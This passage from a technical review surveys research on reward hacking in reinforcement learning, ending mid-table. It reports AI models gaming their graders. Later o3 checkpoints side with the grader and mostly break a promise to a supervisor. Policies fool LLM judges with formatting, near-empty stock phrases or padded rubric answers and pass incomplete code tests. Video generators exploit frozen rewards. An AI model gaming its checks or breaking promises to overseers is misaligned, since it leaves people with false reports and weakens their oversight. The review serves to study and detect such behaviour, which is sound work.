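Behaviour alone doesn't distinguish a reward-seeking model from a well-intentioned one when the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore gave models false beliefs that put the two in conflict. They fine-tuned a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. One set of documents describes a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the model was trained on documents with the preferences swapped. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks and calculated

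gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

where R is the share of solutions that use comprehensions. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents give users the opposite preference because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too, and an early version of the method, which described one party at a time, failed for that reason. The documents also describe only what people and graders prefer, never how an AI model behaves, so the model has no behaviour to copy from them. The researchers didn't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test and respond to that instead.

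The researchers checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three sets of tasks, it slightly favoured the grader for the version trained to please users. They put this down to that version's training, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

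Højmark and colleagues then took four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, with no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style, both directions of conflict, and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to favour the grader over each of the other three grew from the early to the late checkpoint. The pairings without the grader changed less, so later checkpoints weren't just more responsive to documents about any authority. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

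Another experiment gave the model a moral choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise. The last column converts the gap to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the scale the researchers used for coding style because a rate close to 0 or 100 per cent has little room to change.

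| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. Believing that the grader rewards honesty almost eliminated the broken promises, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a regulatory report, also produced a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

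These experiments measure how strongly behaviour responds to implanted beliefs. The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking because tracking the grader reliably scores well under almost any reward. Later checkpoints might instead have absorbed the documents better, or remembered them more often because they reason for longer. Højmark and colleagues examined these and other alternatives and found that none adequately explained the results. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a similar drift without implanted beliefs, in which a model increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions as capabilities training progressed.

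There is also some evidence that training on reward hacks has this effect. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that outside researchers had trained to hack their rewards. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

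The effect did not replicate, however, when *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it does make it harder to assume that any run of this kind will produce reward-seeking.

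### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

One reason for such differences could be the range of tasks in training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

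Training on more environments may favor reward-seeking over tricks specific to one environment. Suppose a run makes 10,000 updates, divided equally among 10 environments. A trick that works in only one of them can be reinforced at most 1,000 times, whereas working out what the grader rewards could be reinforced in all 10,000 updates. With 1,000 environments, the limit for the trick falls to 10, while the limit for the general strategy stays at 10,000. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the diversity needed by roughly the same factor.

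If the prediction is right, it complicates the usual remedy for a narrow trick, which is to add training tasks where the trick fails. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may not work on a reward-seeking model, because a policy that correctly predicts what the grader will reward in the new tasks will score highly there too. Their o3 experiments don't test the prediction about variety, since they compare stages of a single run rather than runs with different mixtures of tasks.

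## Judges that check answers and rubrics

Developers can make a judge's task easier by giving it a reference answer for a factual question, or a rubric (a list of criteria that a good answer should meet) for an open-ended one. The judge then only has to check whether the policy's answer matches the reference or meets the criteria. Style and flattery should sway it less because it no longer has to form an overall impression. Policies have still learned to exploit both kinds of judge, sometimes in experiments designed to study the problem and at least twice by accident.

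### A sudden jump on SimpleQA

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes one of the accidents. Su compared four small models under four mixtures of rewards, for a total of 16 GRPO runs. For one of the rewards, GPT-4o compared the policy's answers to factual questions from HotpotQA with the reference answers, and returned 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Su also tested the models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in training, again with GPT-4o as the judge.

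Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked normal. In the other, which trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone, GPT-4o marked about 5 per cent of the SimpleQA answers correct for roughly 400 steps, then about 95 per cent within a few hundred more. Su was suspicious because the rise was so abrupt and no other run had a similar one. It was also hard to believe because training on HotpotQA gives a small model little opportunity to learn the unrelated facts that SimpleQA tests.

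Su then searched the responses for the reference answer or its significant words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 47 responses correct (31.3 per cent), but 40 of those didn't contain the reference answer. Only 10 of the 150 responses contained it (6.7 per cent), compared with 12 before training, so the search found no sign that the model knew more than before. A text search can miss a correct answer in different words, but this one found the reference in seven of the eight answers accepted from the untrained model, so it was probably good enough for this purpose. Su doesn't explain why GPT-4o accepted so many fewer answers in this sample than on the training curve.

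The judge graded consistently, giving at least 95 per cent of the responses the same grade in all five of Su's repeat gradings. The layout of the responses had changed. On HotpotQA, 59 per cent of the policy's responses had headers and 55 per cent had a section of made-up "key context", while no other run exceeded 22 and 13 per cent respectively. To test whether layout alone could raise the score, Su asked GPT-4o to add headers and bullet points to the untrained model's answers without changing their content. That model's SimpleQA score rose from 5.3 to 17.3 per cent, and to 20.0 per cent when a newer OpenAI model did the reformatting. Some of that gain might come from the reformatter correcting answers, and Su doesn't report repeating the text search on the new versions. Reformatting the hacked model's responses had mixed results. Its HotpotQA score fell by 4 to 5 points, while its SimpleQA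 score rose by 10 points with one reformatter and fell by 1 with the other.

GRPO may partly explain the suddenness. If the judge wrongly accepts one of eight answers and rejects the rest, the accepted answer gets an advantage of +2.65, and no correct answer is reinforced. Converting these verdicts to win rates wouldn't help, because the group would still have only two reward values and the advantages would be the same.

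Su replaced the original grading prompt, which was long and full of worked examples, with a five-line prompt that has the judge check only whether the two answers mean the same thing. The problem hasn't come back in many later runs. This is encouraging, but the old prompt caused it in only one of 16 runs. At that rate, there is about a 14 per cent chance that 30 further runs would all be clean.

### Near-empty answers

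*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the other, more extreme accident. During training with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged. The policy had stopped answering questions and was writing only stock phrases for introducing a solution, which the judge accepted even though it had the reference answer in its prompt. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors by such judges, reports that 94 per cent of the policy's outputs became the same phrase. It also describes a different experiment in which training collapsed in five of ten runs on a set of mathematics problems, and 88 per cent of the false positives were empty outputs.

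Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on five sets of questions, using ten responses with no content. Some were stock phrases, and others were a single symbol or a blank space. Accepting any of these responses is an error, so the table gives false positive rates. The worst case is the highest rate for any one response on any one set of questions.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
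| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B (the proposed fix) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Judges' accuracy on ordinary answers predicted these rates poorly. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders more closely than Qwen2.5-7B did (0.88 versus 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but it accepted about five times as many empty responses. A judge that is accurate on the outputs people normally test it with can therefore still fail on the outputs a policy finds during training.

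To fix this, Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentence and labelled them incorrect. They added these to 160,000 graded answers from earlier work and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. A model that other researchers had trained on the 160,000 alone already had an average false positive rate of 1.1 per cent, so most of the improvement came from ordinary grading training. The extra examples mainly lowered the worst-case rate, from 11.5 to 2.9 per cent. Agreement with human graders barely changed. However, the test used a fixed list of responses, while a policy can keep generating new ones during training.

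Other remedies were less reliable. Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8 to 50.9 per cent, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6 to 40.4. Removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference, cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate on school mathematics from 87.6 per cent to zero. On general reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1, and judges often can't grade those properly without the question.

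### Rubric scores that rise while answers get worse

A rubric replaces one verdict with many small ones. Each prompt has its own criteria, such as "lists at least three symptoms", and each criterion k has a weight w_k. A language model, called the verifier, records g_k = 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. When all the weights are positive, the reward is

R = Σ w_k g_k / Σ w_k

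A policy can raise the reward R without improving its answers if the verifier credits criteria that the answers don't meet. It can also actually meet the criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures the two problems separately.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics but did not influence training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 per cent of the criteria in each subject.

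Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the verifier's newly credited criteria, by weight, all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science, so by the end most of the apparent progress was false according to the panel. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and showed no upward trend. Larger policy models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same rise against GPT-4o-mini.

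Results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark that uses rubrics written by physicians, support the panel's. The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B finished at 0.316.

The verifiers made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They credited a criterion when the answer met only part of it, treated something as stated when the answer only implied it, or accepted a related point instead of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. If verifiers also tend to fail on the same answers, combining several of them would remove fewer errors than if they failed independently, as with the correlated judges discussed earlier.

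A better verifier didn't fix the gaps in the rubric. The researchers had the panel of three models compare the untrained model's medical answers with those of the policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

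The likely cause is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, while less than 9 per cent penalised errors or unwanted content. Suppose a rubric has nine criteria for points to include and one that forbids false statements, all with equal weight. A short, accurate answer that covers four points scores 0.5. A long answer that covers six points and contains a false statement scores 0.6, so GRPO favours it. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this explanation by rebalancing the rubrics and retraining, so it rests on correlations. They also ran each configuration only once.

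The reversal may not be due to comparative judging. The panel read both answers together when it judged without the rubric, but its prompt also included instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The policy had learned to write almost exactly that kind of list. A judge that scored each answer alone with the same instructions might well have caught it too.

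Several later methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria during training so the policy can't optimize for one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) deals with judges that give high marks to empty assurances and generic safety advice when the required content is missing.

### Planting a known bias in the judge

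An ordinary judge has many biases, and nobody has a full list of them, so it is hard to study why a policy finds one before another. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting one bias at a time. One judge scored each answer against its rubric, and a second looked for a particular feature:

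reward = rubric score + 0.5 if the feature is present

The feature was certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself or a specific layout. Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on either instruction following or health questions. They recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they could estimate when hacking began. Their estimate was the first step at which the bonus made up enough of the reward and enough of the high-scoring answers had the feature.

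The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations. The exceptions were blessings in instruction following and layout in health.

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Hacking begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | Step 301 |
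| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

The odds ratio is the odds that a successful answer has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, measured over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, so training on the task itself may have worked against it, and the policy took much longer to exploit it. Six runs aren't many, but the pattern is fairly consistent.

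Once hacking had begun, its speed seemed to depend on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the layout 66 per cent of the time and the others at least 95 per cent. The layout hack took about 140 steps to spread from 20 to 30 per cent of high-scoring answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. This is a reason to doubt that rank conversion would stop such hacks. Rank conversion could even strengthen a bias that is just large enough to reverse the order of two answers with close scores.

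Hacking also made the models worse. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the policy scored 33.3 after training on the rubric score alone and between 23.7 and 27.3 after training with a planted bias. On HealthBench, self-praise reduced the score from 47.4 to 36.1. Results were mixed on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers. The self-praising policy from the instruction task scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without a bias, but the self-praising policy from the health task did worse than its counterpart. Wang and colleagues suspect that some hacked answers suit the pairwise judge's preferences. If so, comparing two answers side by side doesn't reliably expose a hack.

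### Early warning

Training can reinforce a trick only if the policy sometimes uses it and the judge accepts it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) proposes measuring how often each happens before training. *SimHack* (2026) shows that the same starting model can begin to hack at very different times under different training settings, so the policy's initial rate of hacking isn't enough by itself to predict when hacking will begin. Developers therefore also need signs they can monitor during a run.

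One such sign requires no outside judge. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. A smaller gap means the policy already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric. Within each run, the gap tracked the panel's reward closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in that reward. GPT-4o-mini's own reward kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't indicate when to stop training. The gap can't reveal what the rubric leaves out, though, because it is measured using the rubric.

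Wang and colleagues instead had a language-model agent search the training logs for the start of hacking. The agent could not see the separate rubric score or the bonus. The best version's estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of an 82-step error in the layout run. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step in isolation, missed three of the six hacks. The agent compares early answers with late ones, so it is better suited to dating a hack than to predicting one.

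Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tried to predict hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems, using an incomplete set of software tests as the reward instead of an AI judge. They counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80 per cent of these tests but scored below 10 per cent on the full set. At each checkpoint they showed the model a fixed collection of hacks and asked whether each program solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and how the program might be exploiting them. Two other models marked the replies from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of hacks for which the model got at least 4 on all three questions.

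Averaged over runs, the PRIME score passed 0.35 near step 124, and sustained hacking began near step 164. The 0.35 threshold is only descriptive, but Beigi and colleagues say that the score also passes nearby thresholds before sustained hacking begins. A comparison between checkpoints is more convincing. Twenty steps after checkpoints where the score was high but fewer than 5 per cent of the model's programs were hacks, the hacking rate reached 37 per cent. It reached only 25 per cent after checkpoints where the score was low, even though 15 to 30 per cent of programs were already hacks.

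Fixing the reward reduced the hacking but didn't remove the ability behind it. When the researchers switched to the full tests around step 180, the hacking rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent within 20 steps and later to 3 per cent, but the PRIME score stayed near 0.73. When they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Replacing a faulty judge partway through training might leave a similar ability in place. The probe would be harder to use with an AI judge because it needs examples of successful hacks, and developers often don't know a judge's weaknesses in advance.

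The Evaluator Stress Test, from Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, resembles Su's reformatting experiment but runs throughout training. It rewrites an output five times to change the layout while keeping the content, and five times to change the wording or condense the content while keeping the layout. If D_layout and D_content are the average falls in the judge's score, the test calculates

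G = D_layout / (D_layout + D_content)

and flags the output when G is above 0.6. For a good summary in the paper, the falls are 0.08 and 0.15, so G is 0.35. For a repetitive one full of bullet points, the score falls by 0.31 when the layout changes and rises by 0.12 when the content does, which gives 1.63. The test flags the right summary, but the paper also states that G always lies between 0 and 1, so the formula needs a rule for scores that rise.

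The complete system adds other detectors to this test. In video games, simulated robotics and grid worlds, it had a precision of 78.4 per cent and a recall of 81.7 per cent on 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, who found hacking in 21.3 per cent of them. At those rates, it would catch 174 of the 213 hacks in 1,000 episodes and raise 48 false alarms. Those other detectors analyse things like actions and game rewards, so these results are weak evidence about AI judges. For language models, Akter and colleagues report a precision of 74.2 per cent and a recall of 78.6 per cent on 1,200 examples. The paper gives the same figures for its best single combination of task and judge, but its ablation table lists 71.7 and 75.2 per cent for the full system. In runs with ten checkpoints, the warning typically came three checkpoints before human raters noticed a decline.

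Changing the layout is much less useful when the hack is in the content. By itself, the stress test caught only 12 to 18 per cent of confident falsehoods, sycophantic replies and invented citations, while tracking the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores caught 67 to 71 per cent. The stress test might well have caught the SimpleQA policy, which used headers and bullet points. It would probably have been less effective on the medical answers that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, which scored well largely because they included so much.

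## Video generators trained against a fixed reward

Image generators trained on learned rewards tend to drift in colour and lighting. Video generators can also produce less motion as they train, and researchers have seen this with rewards of very different designs. In most of these experiments, the reward model stays fixed during training, so it never learns from the unusual videos that the generator starts to produce.

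### A frozen reward that reads latents

Wan2.1, a family of open text-to-video models from Alibaba, generates video by removing noise from a latent, a compressed grid of numbers that a separate decoder then turns into frames. Most video reward models take finished frames as input, so gradients from the reward have to pass back through the decoder. Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, ran out of GPU memory when they tried this with all 81 frames of a clip. They instead built a reward model from the generator's first eight layers, and this model can score a latent while it is still noisy. On image-to-video clips, it agreed with annotators about motion quality 84 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for VideoAlign, a widely used frame-based reward model.

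A fixed reward can be very easy to exploit. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a latent reward model on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, froze it, and used it to train the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1. With no other constraint on the generator, the reward reached about 0.95 out of 1 within 20 updates. The videos began to blur around step 15, developed grid-like artefacts by step 24 and collapsed by step 100.

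The researchers then added the generator's original training loss on real videos, which acts as an anchor in roughly the way a KL penalty does for a language model. The damage was slower but still severe:

| Step | Reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

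The last three columns come from VBench, a standard benchmark for generated video. Dynamic degree is the percentage of test videos that VBench counts as moving. Of the 72 videos Su and colleagues tested, the number with noticeable motion fell from 49 to 20. Imaging quality covers flaws such as blur and noise. Subject consistency measures how alike the main subject looks from frame to frame, and it rose because a subject that hardly moves looks much the same in each frame.

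In a separate comparison of methods, Su and colleagues include a model trained on a fixed reward. By step 500 it had lost almost no motion, but its imaging quality had fallen to 60.01. They don't explain why this differs from the run in the table. Quality got worse in both runs, but how it gets worse may vary between runs.

They conclude that the generator comes to produce latents unlike any in the reward model's training data, where its scores are no longer reliable. Gao and colleagues blamed this kind of extrapolation for most of the downturn in language models. Before training, generated latents already scored higher than real ones, 0.666 against 0.551. By step 1,000 the gap had doubled, from 0.115 to 0.241. The generated latents had also bunched together, with the typical distance between neighbours, relative to the distance among real latents, shrinking from 1.16 to 0.74. When the researchers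 plotted a larger set of samples, real and generated latents formed two almost completely separate clusters. These clusters are weak evidence on their own, because generated latents might have looked different from the start. The growing score gap is better evidence, because quality was falling at the same time.

Su and colleagues give three reasons why this happens so quickly with latents. Latents are continuous, so training can raise the reward through tiny changes, whereas a language model has to replace one token with another. The reward model also takes the generator's output directly, without a decoder in between. Finally, the gradient has a short path, through a single denoising step and through layers that the generator and reward model share. These reasons are plausible, but the experiments don't separate them, and rewards computed from frames fail too. In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026),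 training against the image reward model PickScore soon made videos worse than they were before that training. Training against VideoAlign improved them at first and then made them worse.

The layer that supplied the reward model's features made a large difference. With features from the eighth block of the network, the reward model picked the preferred video in 76.4 per cent of test pairs, and the generator took 850 updates to fall below a dynamic degree of 30. With features from the sixteenth block, accuracy was 71.6 per cent and the generator fell below 30 after only 290 updates. The fourth block gave the lowest accuracy, 68.2 per cent, but the generator took 420 updates to fall below 30, so accuracy on test pairs was only a rough guide to how many updates this would take.

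A frozen latent reward doesn't always suppress motion. Mi and colleagues alternated between training on their reward and training on real videos, which raised the dynamic degree of a 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 model from 68.06 to 76.39. Training on real videos alone lowered it to 62.50, so the reward seems to have helped. Their annotators judged motion quality specifically, while Su and colleagues' frozen model learned from general preference pairs. Their generator was also about ten times larger, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

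### Refitting the reward during training

Su and colleagues propose CoRe, which keeps the reward model up to date during training. In each round, the generator produces new videos, and the training program updates the reward model's final layers about ten times and then the generator once. CoRe therefore refits the reward model hundreds of times within a run, whereas Baldo and colleagues had retrained one once between runs, with little benefit.

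The reward model learns from three kinds of video: good real ones, poor real ones (for instance, with static or unstable motion), and the generator's latest output. If their raw scores are p, n and g, the loss is

log(1 + e^(g − p)) + 0.5 · log(1 + e^(n − p))

Each term is the Bradley-Terry loss with the good real video as the winner. With the first term alone, the reward model could lower its loss by detecting any trace of generation, including traces that people can't see. The second term also requires it to distinguish good real videos from poor ones. Neither term compares the generated video with the poor real one, and the loss always treats generated videos as the losers, however good they become.

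The generator's objective also changed. An early version trained the generator towards a fixed score of 0.9, which it could never reach because the refitted reward model gave both real and generated latents about 0.55. The final version uses the loss max(0, p − g), where g is the generated video's score and p is now the score of a real video for the same prompt. This loss falls to zero once the generated video scores as well as the real one. An additional "kernel" term pulls the generated video's internal features towards those of the real video, and the anchor on real videos remains.

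| Training | Step | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.06 | 67.91 |
| Refitting with fixed target | 300 | 89.67 | 63.75 |
| Same run, continued | 750 | 19.44 | 62.10 |
| Fixed target, from shared start | 500 | 56.94 | 64.09 |
| Relative target, from shared start | 500 | 69.44 | 65.85 |
| Relative target and kernel term, from shared start | 600 | 86.72 | 64.40 |

Refitting the reward model alone failed, so keeping it up to date is evidently not enough if the generator keeps optimizing against it. Motion increased at first and then almost disappeared, and a run with a higher learning rate collapsed even sooner, to 16.67 at step 450.

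The last three rows all start from the generator at step 300 of the first run, when its dynamic degree was 89.67. The relative target kept much more of that motion than the fixed one did, though it still lost some. This result is relevant to ranking because the relative target measures each video against another video. But the relative target also pushes the generator much less. Its loss was zero on 44 per cent of steps and averaged 0.04, compared with 0.33 for the fixed target. This weaker pressure alone might explain the improvement.

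The kernel term recovered most of the motion, partly because the generator copies the camera and object movement of the matching real video. None of the listed runs used this term without the reward, so it's hard to say how much the reward contributed. An appendix gives lower figures for the full method at step 600, with a dynamic degree of 81.9 or 84.7, depending on the weight of the kernel term, and imaging quality of about 61. By either set of figures, the frames were worse than the untrained model's.

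Su and colleagues describe CoRe as stable at step 600. The slower run with refitting alone still had a dynamic degree of 77.78 at step 400 and collapsed some time before step 750, so a longer CoRe run would be useful. CoRe raised the overall VBench score from 83.96 to 84.92. This is a small gain on one small model, although the whole run took only about eight GPU-hours.

### Why still videos score well

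Motion gives a generator more chances to make visible mistakes, such as a hand that changes shape as it waves. *DenseDPO* (2025) reports that annotators tend to prefer slow clips without artefacts to lively clips with them. VisionReward, a reward model trained on such preferences, scored static videos well above the originals. *McSc* (2025) reports a similar problem in its own reward model, whose scores for motion correlated negatively with its scores for other aspects of quality. A generator that maximises the total score will therefore tend to reduce motion.

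This has also happened in GRPO training. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) trained the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 against several rewards. Training with VideoReward (also called VideoAlign) or a second existing reward model lowered dynamic degree, while training with the paper's own reward, which adapts its criteria to the prompt, raised it from 58.6 to 70.8.

Even a reward based on physics can favour stillness. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, wanted falling, thrown and sliding objects to move with constant acceleration. They used optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moves between one frame and the next. If f_t is the flow at frame t, constant acceleration means that

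f_(t+1) − 2f_t + f_(t−1) = 0

and their reward penalises the squared size of the left-hand side. An object that never moves satisfies the equation perfectly, because all three flows are zero. The generator could also lower the penalty by making the object vanish. To prevent this, Le and colleagues added a second reward that compares the object's appearance with a simulated video of the same scene.

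The Chinese company Meituan used HPSv3, a reward model for single images, to improve the visual quality of LongCat-Video, a 13.6-billion-parameter video generator it has released. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) says that exploiting HPSv3 made the videos static. One of the two HPSv3 rewards was the average score of a clip's frames. This average gives no credit for movement, so a clip that repeats one excellent frame gets that frame's score.

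The developers added a reward for motion quality and another for matching the prompt, both based on VideoAlign and fine-tuned on their own annotations. The motion model scored videos with certain colours higher, so they trained and ran it on greyscale video. They calculated a GRPO advantage for each reward separately and trained on the weighted sum. If a still clip has an advantage of +1 for visual quality and −1.5 for motion, and both weights are 1, the sum is −0.5 and the update makes such clips less likely.

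LongCat-Video's training also avoids the extra weight that GRPO normally gives to groups whose clips all score nearly alike. It divides by the largest standard deviation found in any group in the batch instead of each group's own. The report illustrates the static videos and the effect of the motion reward with example frames, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

Later projects have tried more direct corrections. *Diffusion-APO* (2026) adds 10,000 examples with artificially slowed videos to the training data of its preference models, so that they learn to score slow motion lower. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) combines HPSv3 and VideoAlign with a motion reward calculated from optical flow. One version of this reward rises with the amount of movement up to a set level, then falls back to zero, so the generator can't keep raising its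 reward by making everything move faster.

### Shortcuts under combined rewards

Adding rewards together helps only if the generator can't raise one by lowering another. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* that it often can. Rapid flicker or a shaking camera can raise a motion score while making the video look worse, and a generator can match a prompt's words in an otherwise implausible scene.

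TaRoS's developers trained the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1 on VideoAlign's three scores, first with fixed weights and then with TaRoS. The LAION score, which measures aesthetic appeal, is the only score in this table not used in training. Higher is better for every score.

| | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.448 | 0.291 | −1.914 | 5.224 |
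| Fixed weights | 3.412 | 0.302 | −1.172 | 5.246 |
| TaRoS | 3.501 | 0.309 | −0.711 | 5.252 |

With fixed weights, motion and text alignment improved while visual quality fell slightly. Training on only two rewards had raised visual quality to 3.493, so adding the third seems to have created the conflict.

Li, Liang and colleagues identify a second problem, which they call saturation. As training continues, a reward may give all the clips in a group nearly the same score. The ordering within the group then depends largely on noise, but GRPO still trains on it.

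TaRoS recalculates the reward weights for every group. A reward gets more weight when its average score in the group passes a threshold, and when a few clips stand out clearly from the rest. The second condition uses an index that is 0 when all the scores are equal and 1 when only one clip scores above zero. TaRoS converts the results into weights that add up to 1, so a saturated reward loses influence without disappearing. It then uses the weights to combine the scores and calculates the usual GRPO advantage.

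The evidence that this reduces hacking is fairly weak. Three of the four measures in the table are the training rewards themselves, and on the fourth TaRoS beats fixed weights by only 0.006. A study with 65 raters compared TaRoS with the untrained model, not with fixed weights. On visual quality, about 52 per cent of responses favoured TaRoS and 17 per cent favoured the untrained model. The VBench results for Wan2.1 leave out dynamic degree, so they don't show whether the videos kept their motion. Li, Liang and colleagues say their method mitigates reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

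One paper recommends replacing VideoAlign with a large general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. It grouped 2,000 real videos by subject and compared how much each judge's scores varied. The standard deviation relative to the mean was 55.84 for VideoAlign and 3.4 for Qwen. If a reward model favours certain subjects, a generator can score well by producing more of them. But low variation doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since a judge that gave every video the same score would have no variation at all.

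### Edited videos with the motion removed

The studies above mostly infer a reward's bias from what happens in training. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, tested for it directly. They took videos that AI models had edited according to instructions and made three altered copies of each, all the same length as the original. One showed every second frame twice, one showed every fourth frame four times, and one repeated the first frame for the whole clip. A reward that is sensitive to motion should score the original highest.

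| Reward | Top score goes to an altered copy | Prefers original to every-second-frame copy | Prefers original to frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
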